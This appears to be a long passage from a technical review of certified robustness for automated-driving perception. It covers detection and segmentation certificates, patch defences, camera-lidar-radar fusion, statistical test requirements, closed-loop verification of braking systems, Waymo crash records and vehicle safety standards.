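| Box | The box keeps its label and still overlaps the object sufficiently |
| Class for each pixel | At least a given share of the pixels keep their class |
| Distance | The estimate stays within a given error |
| Track | The object keeps its identity, and its position and speed stay within limits |

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap, and a common requirement is at least 0.5.

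On test images, a certificate can compare the output with the true boxes or classes, but on the road there are no true labels. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines stability as the share of pixels that keep their class when the image changes. As with single labels, a stable segmentation can be wrong.

### Bounding the edges of a box

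Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, extended smoothing from class votes to numerical outputs. Their detector runs on many noisy copies of the image and returns the median position of each box edge. They chose the median because a few very wrong boxes can shift an average a long way but barely affect a median.

For any position t, the proof treats the share of copies with a predicted left edge to the left of t as a vote share, so the Gaussian theorem limits how much that share can change. If the image changes by an l2 distance of at most ε, the new median lies between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the original positions. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles are at pixels 90 and 110, no allowed change can move the median edge outside that range.

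A full certificate takes four steps:

1. Make 2,000 noisy copies, remove most of the noise with a denoising network, and run the detector on each copy.
2. Group the boxes by label and location, and sort them within each group. Without this step, a box for a dog in one copy might line up with a box for a car in another.
3. Estimate the median and the two percentiles for each edge, and treat the label as a fifth number whose limits must coincide.
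4. Try all 16 combinations of extreme edge positions, and certify the box if even the worst has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box.

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the median box matches it. If each edge can move by up to 10 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.64, which occurs when all four edges move inwards. If each edge can move by up to 15 pixels, the worst IoU falls to 0.49 and the certificate fails.

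Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 images from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. They measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Without smoothing, the YOLOv3 detector scored 48.7%. Smoothing lowered this to 32.0%, and the certified score at a radius of 0.36 was 4.2%. A change of 0.36, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, shifts each value by about a quarter of a grey level.

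Two detectors with higher ordinary scores had lower certified scores, at 1.7% and 1.5%. An attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues think the detector is much more robust than its certificate shows. But the attack was weak, because it took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies. Chiang and colleagues accept that the certified scores are far below what real applications need.

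### Patches that hide an object

A sticker that makes a detector miss a pedestrian is more dangerous than one that shifts the pedestrian's box. *DetectorGuard* (2021) combines an ordinary detector with an image classifier certified against patches. The classifier checks each part of the image for signs of an object, and the system raises an alarm if it finds them where the detector has drawn no box. For a certified object, no patch within the threat model can prevent both the detection and the alarm.

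The tests used COCO, the similar PASCAL VOC dataset, and the driving dataset KITTI. Performance on clean images was close to that of leading detectors. An alarm signals that something may be hidden but does not detect the object, so the vehicle still needs a safe way to respond.

Instead of raising an alarm, a later defence, ObjectSeeker, masks parts of the image, much as PatchCleanser does for classifiers. It combines the boxes found in differently masked copies of the image, so the detector can still find the object if one mask covers the whole patch and leaves enough of the object visible. The resulting box may fit only the visible part. Both guarantees cover only attacks that hide objects, so they do not rule out false boxes or wrong labels.

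### A class for every pixel

Segmenting a street photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels requires more than a million classifications. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) addresses two problems with certifying each pixel separately by voting. First, a single unstable pixel, perhaps where the road meets the pavement, can reduce the certified radius for the whole picture to zero. Second, if each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, a picture could contain about 1,000 false ones.

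The SegCertify method fixes a threshold τ in advance and abstains on every pixel where it cannot show that the top class has more than a share τ of the votes. All the other pixels keep their class for any l2 change to the image of up to σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

For the guarantee to hold for all these pixels, the method has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the permitted failure rate by the number of pixels. An overall rate of 0.1% then allows each pixel a failure rate of about one in a billion. Stable pixels can meet this limit with few copies, because if a class had a true share of 0.75, the chance of 73 unanimous votes would be below one in a billion. The method abstains on the remaining pixels.

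On Cityscapes, a standard set of German street scenes, Fischer and colleagues certified the correct class for up to 88% of pixels. The mean IoU, which weights every class equally, was 0.6. On Pascal Context, which has more varied scenes, the figures were 55% and 0.2. Most abstentions occur where classes meet, so they are likely to be most common on thin or distant objects, which are nearly all edge. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) replaces some abstentions with a coarser class, such as "vehicle" instead of "car", which may be as useful for deciding whether to brake.

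### Segmentation with one network run

Massena and colleagues instead built a segmentation network with a known Lipschitz constant. The constant limits how far the scores of all pixels together can move, so changing the classes of more pixels takes a larger perturbation. Changing one pixel's class takes a perturbation of at least r, the pixel's certified radius, which is calculated from the lead of its top class, as for a single label. Changing several pixels takes at least the square root of the sum of their squared r values. To find the worst case, a program sorts the pixels by r and counts how many, starting with the smallest r, can be changed within ε. If every r were 0.001, a perturbation of 0.1 could change at most 10,000 pixels, or 1% of a million-pixel picture.

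The table compares this method with SegCertify on Cityscapes. Certified accuracy counts abstentions as errors, and SegCertify ran on only 100 images because it is slow.

| Method | l2 radius | Network runs | Certified pixel accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 0.1 | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 |
| SegCertify | 0.1 | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 |
| SegCertify | 0.1 | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 |
| Lipschitz | 0.17 | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 |
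| SegCertify | 0.17 | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 |

Massena and colleagues describe their Lipschitz network as about 600 times faster than SegCertify at comparable accuracy. Their timings suggest that much of this advantage comes from how they ran SegCertify. Going from 60 to 120 network runs added only three seconds, so the runs take up little of SegCertify's one-minute total. Most of the rest is probably spent on a statistical test for each pixel. With 120 runs there are only 121 possible vote counts, so a program could calculate the test results once and look them up. The Lipschitz network would then be roughly 60 times faster, which is still a large advantage in a moving vehicle.

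Both radii are extremely small for images of this size. An l2 change of 0.1 can alter only 650 of the image's 3.1 million values by one grey level each.

The guarantee is also much weaker for people than the overall accuracy suggests. On unmodified images, the Lipschitz network's IoU for the class "person" is 47.4%. The guaranteed IoU falls to 31.8% at a radius of 0.01, 11.4% at 0.05 and 3.8% at 0.1, where certified pixel accuracy is still 81.8%. People occupy few pixels, so an attacker could concentrate the whole perturbation on them. These values are lower bounds, and no attack has been shown to reach them. But a guarantee of 3.8% is of no practical use for avoiding pedestrians, and a safety claim based on the average over all pixels would obscure this.

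### Certifying a camera and lidar together

Many automated vehicles combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks that use both to detect the car in front. It covers two movements, a turn of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift to any distance between 10 and 15 metres.

COMMIT divides the range of movement into small steps, such as 0.1 degrees, and applies median smoothing at each one. Let a be the largest image change between any position and the nearest step, divided by the camera noise level, and let b be the same ratio for the point cloud. The median confidence at any position is then at least the Φ(−√(a² + b²)) percentile at one of the steps. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, this is the 31st percentile. With the camera alone it would be the 38th, which gives a tighter bound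 for the same spread of outputs. Adding lidar therefore helps only if the combined network's outputs are consistent enough to make up for the lower percentile.

The tests used 62 simulated scenes for each movement, with images of 64 × 87 pixels. The table shows the share of scenes with certified detection, meaning a confidence of at least 0.8, and with a certified IoU of at least 0.5.

| Network | Sensors | Detection, ±30° | IoU, ±30° | Detection, 10–15 m | IoU, 10–15 m |
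|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | – | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

The missing entry is printed as 99.71%, which is impossible for 62 scenes and higher than the same network's 93.55% under attack.

Huang and colleagues highlight 100% certified detection and 53.2% certified IoU for rotation, but these figures come from different networks. FocalsConv always detects the car but gives no useful guarantee of where it is. CLOCs is the only network with both kinds of guarantee over the full ranges. The paper does not report how many scenes had both for rotation, but the totals for CLOCs imply between 2 and 31 of the 62.

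The choice of network matters as much as the number of sensors. CLOCs had fewer certified detections for rotation than the camera-only network, and FocalsConv had no certified detections for shifts. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, lidar alone had a certified IoU in every scene, but its confidence was always too low for the result to count as a detection.

The certificates also assume that the images and point clouds between two neighbouring steps differ no more than those at the steps, which Huang and colleagues checked in experiments but did not prove in general. Certifying a scene for rotation takes 600,000 noisy samples and a simulator that can render the car at every angle, so the method can test a system before deployment but cannot certify live images from an unfamiliar street.

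*MMCert* (2024) covers a different threat, in which an attacker changes a limited number of elements, such as pixels or 3D points, in each sensor's data. Its guarantee holds when the attacker changes data from both sensors at once, but it does not model object movement.

### When a second sensor helps

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five networks that combine a camera with radar. They altered the data from one sensor at a time in nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. The table compares the weakest of three levels of vertical motion blur with the removal of 70% of the radar points.

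| Network | Measure | Camera blur | Radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection precision | −20% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection precision | −14% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | +37% to +48% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | +251% | +3% |
| DORN | Depth error | +104% | +2% |

The blurs were fixed patterns that used no knowledge of the networks, so a deliberate search could do more damage. The detection losses may also be understated, because only images from the front camera were altered. CRN's precision levelled off near 0.35 under several kinds of strong blur, and much of that remaining precision may have come from the vehicle's other cameras.

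Zhou and colleagues explain that these networks rely mainly on the camera and use radar to refine what it finds. The last column therefore isn't good news about radar, because a radar failure hardly matters only when the network makes little use of radar, which then cannot compensate much for a failed camera. Lidar does not automatically solve the problem either. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked camera-lidar detectors through the camera alone.

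A second sensor can provide a simple guarantee if each sensor has its own detector and the vehicle reacts to any object that either detector reports. An attacker who controls only the camera then cannot hide a car that the lidar detector finds. However, the attacker can create a phantom car by fooling either sensor, and braking hard for a phantom is also dangerous. Requiring both detectors to agree makes phantoms harder to create, but lets an attacker hide a real car by fooling just one sensor.

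Either rule gives a guarantee only if the attacker is limited to one sensor. Huang and colleagues cite a physical attack designed to make an object invisible to camera and lidar at once. Fog and heavy rain can also degrade both. When one cause can affect both sensors, the proof has to cover changes to both at once. If a network merges the two streams, an attacker can influence its output through either one.

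### Distances, lanes and tracks

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed certified robustness for automated-driving perception, covering both images and point clouds. They conclude that smoothing scales to large datasets with a clean-accuracy loss of at most 12%, and that certified fusion may withstand attacks from several sources with more than 60% certified accuracy. The results for structured outputs are less encouraging. Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's precision by about 17 points, and no network in the COMMIT tests exceeded 60% on both detection and IoU over the full range of either movement.

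The certificates in this section cover boxes and pixel classes at a single moment. None covers a complete distance map, a lane's position or an object's track over time. Zhou and colleagues measured errors in distance maps but did not prove bounds on them.

Median smoothing could in principle bound any numerical output, such as the distance at each pixel or the position of a lane marking. The bound would be useful only if the outputs for the noisy copies largely agreed. If the relevant percentiles for a car's distance were 20 and 60 metres, the certificate would be valid but too loose to determine whether the vehicle should brake.

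Tracks are harder to certify because an attacker can alter every frame. Thirty changes of l2 size ε, one for each frame in a second of video, have a combined l2 size of about 5.5ε, so a smoothing certificate for the whole second would need a radius 5.5 times as large as for one frame. But tracking software can often keep following a car when the detector misses it in one frame, so a certificate for the track could tolerate some single-frame failures if it also bounded how many consecutive frames an attacker could spoil.

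## From certified images to a claim about a driving vehicle

A certificate limits how far a change to an image can affect one output of a network. A manufacturer would like to claim much more: the camera network is certified, so the vehicle is safe from such perturbations. That conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The threat model covers the changes that occur on the road.
2. The certified predictions are correct.
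3. The test images represent the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the vehicle.
4. The certificate covers the whole chain from the camera to the driving decision.
5. The proof runs in time.
6. Stable perception leads to safe driving.

Some of these hold for narrow tasks, but no published system satisfies all six.

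### Road conditions and correct answers

Pixel norms describe few physical changes well, and each specialized certificate covers only one or a few kinds of change, while several can occur at once on the road. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST measured how well five object detectors found stop signs in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and checked the results against video from a test vehicle. They report that fog and low sun reduced performance the most, and that performance dropped when bad weather coincided with a partly hidden sign. Separate proofs for uniform fog and for a patch would not cover a foggy sign with a patch on it.

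A certificate proves only that the classifier's answers are stable, so evidence that they are correct has to come from labelled test images. The number of images needed depends on how rare failures must be.

### How many images a test would need

Suppose a network is tested on 50,000 independent images and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^50,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/50,000. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6 in 100,000. At 30 frames a second, or 108,000 frames an hour, that allows an average of up to 6.5 failures an hour. Certified networks fail far more often than this, since even at an l2 radius of 0.5 the best smoothed classifier for ImageNet lacks a correct certificate for about a quarter of images.

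Safety targets are much stricter. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites an illustrative limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. If frames failed independently and every failure were dangerous, the network could fail on only one frame in about 11 trillion. Confirming this at 95% confidence would take 32 trillion images without a failure, or 300 million hours of video, which would take one camera 34,000 years to record.

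Testing can show that a system meets a looser target. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2% of images. Fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 representative images of stop signs would establish, at 99.99% confidence, that the detector meets this target. But 0.2% is about 20 billion times the rate per frame in the previous paragraph.

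Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, did a similar calculation for fatal accidents. They started from the 2019 German figure of at least 250 million kilometres driven per death and required automated vehicles to be 10 to 100 times safer. They counted only one frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven, because closer frames are nearly identical. The test would still need between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual output.

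### Why frames do not fail independently

A car in town moves less than half a metre between frames, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in front of a dark hedge will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next frame. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a miss, the probability of 30 misses in a row would be 10⁻⁶⁰, but a single cause can make the detector miss the pedestrian in all 30 frames.

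50,000 consecutive frames are only 28 minutes of driving and provide far less evidence than 50,000 separate scenes. The number of failed frames is also a poor measure of danger, because a single miss is usually harmless but a long run of misses may not be. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

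A safety argument therefore has to connect errors in single frames to hazards that develop over many. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle turning left across traffic, which may calculate the wrong speed for an oncoming car and turn too early if its detector repeatedly misplaces that car. For each such hazard, the paper proposes a formula that bounds the hazard's probability using the rates of the frame errors that make it up. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimated from highway data that only 19.9% of severe perception errors could lead to a vehicle failure. Counting only those errors lowers the rate by a factor of about five, but getting from 6.5 failed frames an hour to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour requires a reduction by a factor of 650 million.

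Counting failures per hour instead of per frame avoids assuming that frames are independent, but it does not reduce the 300 million hours of testing. Redundancy could reduce them. If two perception systems failed independently, each once in 10,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, and each could be tested with about 30,000 failure-free hours. But Gottschalk and colleagues found that image classifiers' errors had a correlation of about 0.6, even when the networks differed in design and training data. At that correlation, both systems would fail together in about 6 of every 100,000 hours, so the second system would prevent only 40% of failures. Giving the networks different views of the same object lowered the correlation, but not enough to treat them as independent. These experiments used simple academic datasets, and a camera and a radar may share fewer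 errors.

### Whether the test images represent the road

These calculations assume that the test images are a random sample of what the camera will record. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that test images almost never are. Developers usually choose categories and then collect convenient images for each. Statisticians call this quota sampling, and the usual error limits do not apply to it. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers built by the same procedure as the originals. Collecting more images in the same way would not remove the bias.

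A fleet operator, however, could draw test images at random from its own recordings of a defined set of streets. Goldman and Tsotsos accept a similar approach for a hospital, where all the X-rays taken in one year can stand in for the next year's if little changes in between. The operator's sample would lose its value when the vehicles moved to another city or the cameras changed.

No sample of images can account for an attacker, who can choose the sign, the viewing angle and the time of day. If a classifier has certificates for 60% of sign images, the attacker will look for one of the other 40%.

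### Commercial sign recognition and memory across frames

Certificates for sign classifiers usually apply to a cropped picture of a sign. A car has to find the sign first, combine the results from many frames and decide when to act on them. Tests of real cars show how much these other steps matter.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published types of sticker attack on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The stickers were meant to make stop signs and speed limit signs undetectable. The researchers designed them using publicly available networks, since manufacturers keep their own networks secret. They ran each of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times; 28 never worked and two worked every time. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average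 of 51.6% on academic networks in the original papers.

The researchers identified memory as a likely cause. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. If a car remembers signs this way, a sticker can hide a sign only if it works at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each, it has a 0.1% chance of hiding a real sign but a 99.9% chance of making the car register a false one, because one false detection is enough. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier hiding attacks with memory included, some fell from between 50% and 90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

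Differences between the networks must matter as well as memory, because the one car without memory resisted every attack on the road, and both successful attacks were against a car that stored stop signs. Three runs per combination are too few to measure an attack's success rate well, since an attack that succeeds 60% of the time would fail three times in a row 6% of the time. The team drove at 5 miles an hour on sunny afternoons, so the results may not hold at normal speeds or in bad weather.

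The protection a certificate gives also depends on whether the car has memory. If it does, one frame in which the attack provably fails is enough to prevent an attacker from hiding a sign, but keeping out false signs requires protection in every frame. A single certified accuracy therefore cannot measure protection against both attacks.

### Time and distance

A car that relies on a certificate for the current image must finish the proof before it needs to act. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

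s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in kilometres an hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 miles an hour with a reaction time of one second, this gives 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Every further second of computing adds 13.4 metres.

The Lipschitz segmentation network takes 0.1 seconds per image, which adds 1.3 metres by this measure. PatchCleanser takes 0.67 seconds, which adds 9 metres. Smoothing with a diffusion model took 14 seconds for one small photograph, and the car would travel nearly 190 metres in that time. Only certificates that need one or a few network runs are fast enough.

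Developers can instead calculate certificates for recorded images before release, which removes the time limit. The car then has no certificates for the images its camera captures while driving, and the claim again depends on how well the recordings represent what the car encounters on the road.

### Stable perception and safe driving

Errors in perception do not reliably cause driving failures, and a vehicle can fail without them. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested well-known attacks on object detectors in a closed loop, a simulation in which each driving decision changes what the camera sees next. None caused a collision or a traffic violation until the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found little research on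 why some attacks on a model do not make the vehicle fail.

Conversely, *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) found perception errors that look harmless by the usual measures but make the planning software fail. A certificate that a predicted box will overlap the true one by at least 0.5 would permit many errors of this size. Even perfect perception would not be enough to ensure safe driving. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calculated accident rates for a simulated vehicle and found that the failure rate of its driving policy, the part that chooses its actions, had by far the largest effect. Perception failures were too rare in the model to matter as much.

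Many newer systems have no separate perception output to certify, because one network turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA. It disturbed only the cameras, with blur, coloured stripes or false objects. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. The table shows the results for blur at 20 frames a second.

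| Frames with blur | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Disturbing fewer than two frames a second was enough to make Transfuser drive dangerously. Interfuser has a safety controller that limits its actions, which probably helped, but even without an attack it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The other disturbances had irregular effects. False objects within four grey levels reduced Transfuser's score to 23.4 when they appeared in every frame and to 1.1 when they appeared in every fourth frame. With some stripe patterns, Interfuser scored 100, better than with clean images. All the tests used a single route of 1,130 metres, and the scores appear to come from one run each, so chance may explain much of this.

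*Off the Rails* (2026) studied printed patches against end-to-end planners that generate and score possible paths. One planner, DiffusionDrive, came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases with a patch, compared with 4.9% without. Patches with random textures had no systematic effect, so the difference between noise and attack also appears at this larger scale. The benchmark scores short planned paths and does not test driving in a full closed loop.

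Tests on recorded drives and closed-loop tests can lead to opposite conclusions. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained the planner DiffusionDrive on dangerous scenes. Training on scenes that weren't designed for a particular planner gave DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate on recorded drives, but its closed-loop collision rate was 38.8%, slightly worse than the original 37.5%. Training on scenes that targeted DiffusionDrive's own weaknesses lowered the closed-loop rate to 19.2%. Certified accuracy is also measured on recorded images, so improving it may not make a vehicle safer.

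### Proofs about the camera, controller and vehicle

Some researchers therefore try to prove safety for the whole loop. They can write equations for a braking car, but not for the image its camera will record at each distance. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method describes the range of real images mathematically. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that generates an image from the vehicle's position. A verifier can bound this network's outputs like those of any other network, and the paper proved results about an aircraft taxiing along a runway.

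The most complete example for a car is an emergency braking system that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres a second. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 grey image, and another chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1. Every twentieth of a second, the distance d and speed v change to

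d − 0.05v and v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The proof divides all the starting conditions into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres a second, and treats each cell as follows:

1. Simulate thousands of starts. If one ends in a collision, mark the cell as unsafe.
2. Otherwise, bound all the images that the generator can produce for the cell.
3. Bound the distance estimates and braking commands that these images can cause.
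4. Use the equations to bound the next distance and speed, and repeat from step 2 until the car has certainly stopped.
5. If the bounds become too loose, split the cell or work backwards from a collision to show that the car cannot reach one.

The method proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions in the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the cells undecided. In about nine tenths of the unsafe cells, the car starts too close or too fast for any controller to stop in time. This figure is calculated from full braking, which slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop.

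The proof assumes a known speed, a fixed obstacle and brakes that always perform the same way. It is not claimed to account for every rounding error. Most importantly, it covers only images from the generator, which reproduces the simulator's images poorly. The generator's images scored 0.449 against the simulator's on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

Akinwande and colleagues trained a better generator for colour images, with a score of 0.823. One of its inputs is the height of the sun, so a proof covers every height from the horizon to overhead. With this generator they have proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. Another 1,825 remain open, nearly all because they have not yet been analysed. They also had to replace the attention-based distance network with a convolutional one that is easier to verify. The proof does not cover other obstacles, fog, rain, stickers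 or adversarial perturbations, because the generator never produces them.

How closely a generator must match the camera depends on the safety margin. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to produce images that cause the same driving commands as the simulator's camera. The generator makes one image for each state, which gives tighter bounds but leaves out variation in light or weather. Over 20 starts in a braking task, the car's path with the generator differed from its path with the camera images by an average of 4.45% of the range of distances and speeds. The proof would carry over to the camera if the largest possible difference were smaller than the proved margin, but an average does not put a limit on the largest difference.

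Perception contracts avoid generating images altogether. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract as a rule that gives, for each true state of the vehicle, the set of estimates that perception may produce. If the car ahead is 20 metres away, for example, the contract might allow any estimate from 18 to 22. It has to meet two conditions:

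- Conformance: in the stated conditions, the real estimate always lies in the permitted set.
- Correctness: whichever permitted estimate the controller receives, the vehicle stays within a set of safe states.

Developers can prove correctness with ordinary control theory, because it involves no images, but they can only check conformance on data. The contract therefore reduces the problem of the camera to a statistical claim about its errors. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) applied an early form of this idea to lane keeping on a straight road. A robustness certificate could prove a small part of conformance, namely that image changes of a given size cannot push an estimate out of the permitted set.

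Miao and colleagues also use contracts while the vehicle is driving. Their system computes which true states could have produced the current estimate and acts on the most dangerous one. They tested it on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. Their system kept the vehicle safe in 33 of them, and journeys took 2.8% longer. They attribute the 12 failures to a contract that did not fully conform.

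### What crash statistics add

Driving records test the whole system, including the premises that proofs leave open. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune described in November 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The benefit may vary by city, as the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests.

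This is strong evidence that the vehicles drive more safely than people where they operate. Certificates provide no comparable evidence, because they do not measure correct perception, good decisions or the real mix of streets and weather. But the record cannot be credited to the cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several types of sensor indispensable and says that cameras "aren't enough".

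The record is also too short to show that a rare type of failure meets the illustrative target. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. If a type of failure never occurred in that time, its rate would be below about 3 in 10 million hours, but that upper bound is still 28 times the target.

Certificates are stronger evidence than driving records about deliberate attacks. A good record on ordinary streets is weak evidence of how a vehicle would handle an attacker, just as correct results on thousands of noisy copies of an image are weak evidence about the worst direction of change. A certificate covers every attack within its threat model, including those nobody has tried. Developers can also calculate it before the first journey and again after each software update, whereas crash data for the new software take months to build up.

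### The strongest claim for a camera

The evidence supports a precise but narrow claim. In the traffic-sign experiment with mask-aware training, PatchCleanser's procedure certified 60.0% of 2,000 German test images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. If those images are a random sample, the developer could state with 95% confidence:

> For at least 58% of cropped sign images from the same source, this version of the classifier returns the correct label no matter what a single patch of the assumed size and shape contains or where it is placed.

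A claim about a vehicle also requires that the car finds and crops the sign despite the patch, stores every sign it reads, and obeys stored signs. Under these conditions, the patch cannot hide the sign if at least one image covered by the certificate arrives before the car reaches its stopping distance. A manufacturer could measure how often such an image arrives in time on recorded approaches, counting each approach once. The result would be a statistical claim about signs on the recorded streets, with a proof for only one step. It would not rule out false signs, several stickers at once, or an attacker who picks an approach without a certifiable image.

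The certified segmentation network's guarantee for pedestrians was too weak to support a useful claim that the vehicle will detect them, which is the first step toward a claim about how it drives.

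## What safety standards and vehicle regulations require

No major vehicle standard or regulation appears to require a robustness certificate, or to specify how large a perturbation a perception network must withstand. Most require the manufacturer to argue that the vehicle as a whole is safe, often in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A robustness certificate can be part of that evidence.

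| Document | Status in December 2026 | Adversarial perturbation | Formal proof | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, hazards without a fault | Published 2022, due for revision | Cybersecurity threats excluded | Not required | None fixed |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Published 2024, due for revision | Not in its headings | Not required | None fixed |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods | Published 2023, current | Included | Its subject | None fixed |
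| ISO/SAE 21434, vehicle cybersecurity | Published 2021, under review | No specific attack technology | Not required | None fixed |
| UL 4600, safety cases | Third edition, 2023 | Physical attacks and misleading sensor data included | Not required | None fixed |
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | In force since 2021 | Sensor manipulation in general | Not required | None fixed |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted June 2026, one part still open to objections | Not in UN News' summary | Not in UN News' summary | Human driver as benchmark |
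| EU Regulation 2022/1426, automated vehicles | In force, amended 2026 | Left to Regulation 155 | Not required | Indicative, for the whole vehicle |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force, but not directly for type-approved vehicles | Included | Not required | None fixed |

### Between safety and security

Vehicle standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as built but performs too poorly for the situation, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian against low sun. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats (ISO, 2022), which ISO/SAE 21434 covers instead.

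A sticker on a stop sign fits neither standard well, because the act is deliberate but the attacker never touches the car's electronics. A splash of mud in the same place clearly falls under ISO 21448. A patch certificate covers both the sticker and the mud, because its threat model limits the size of the patch regardless of how the patch got there.

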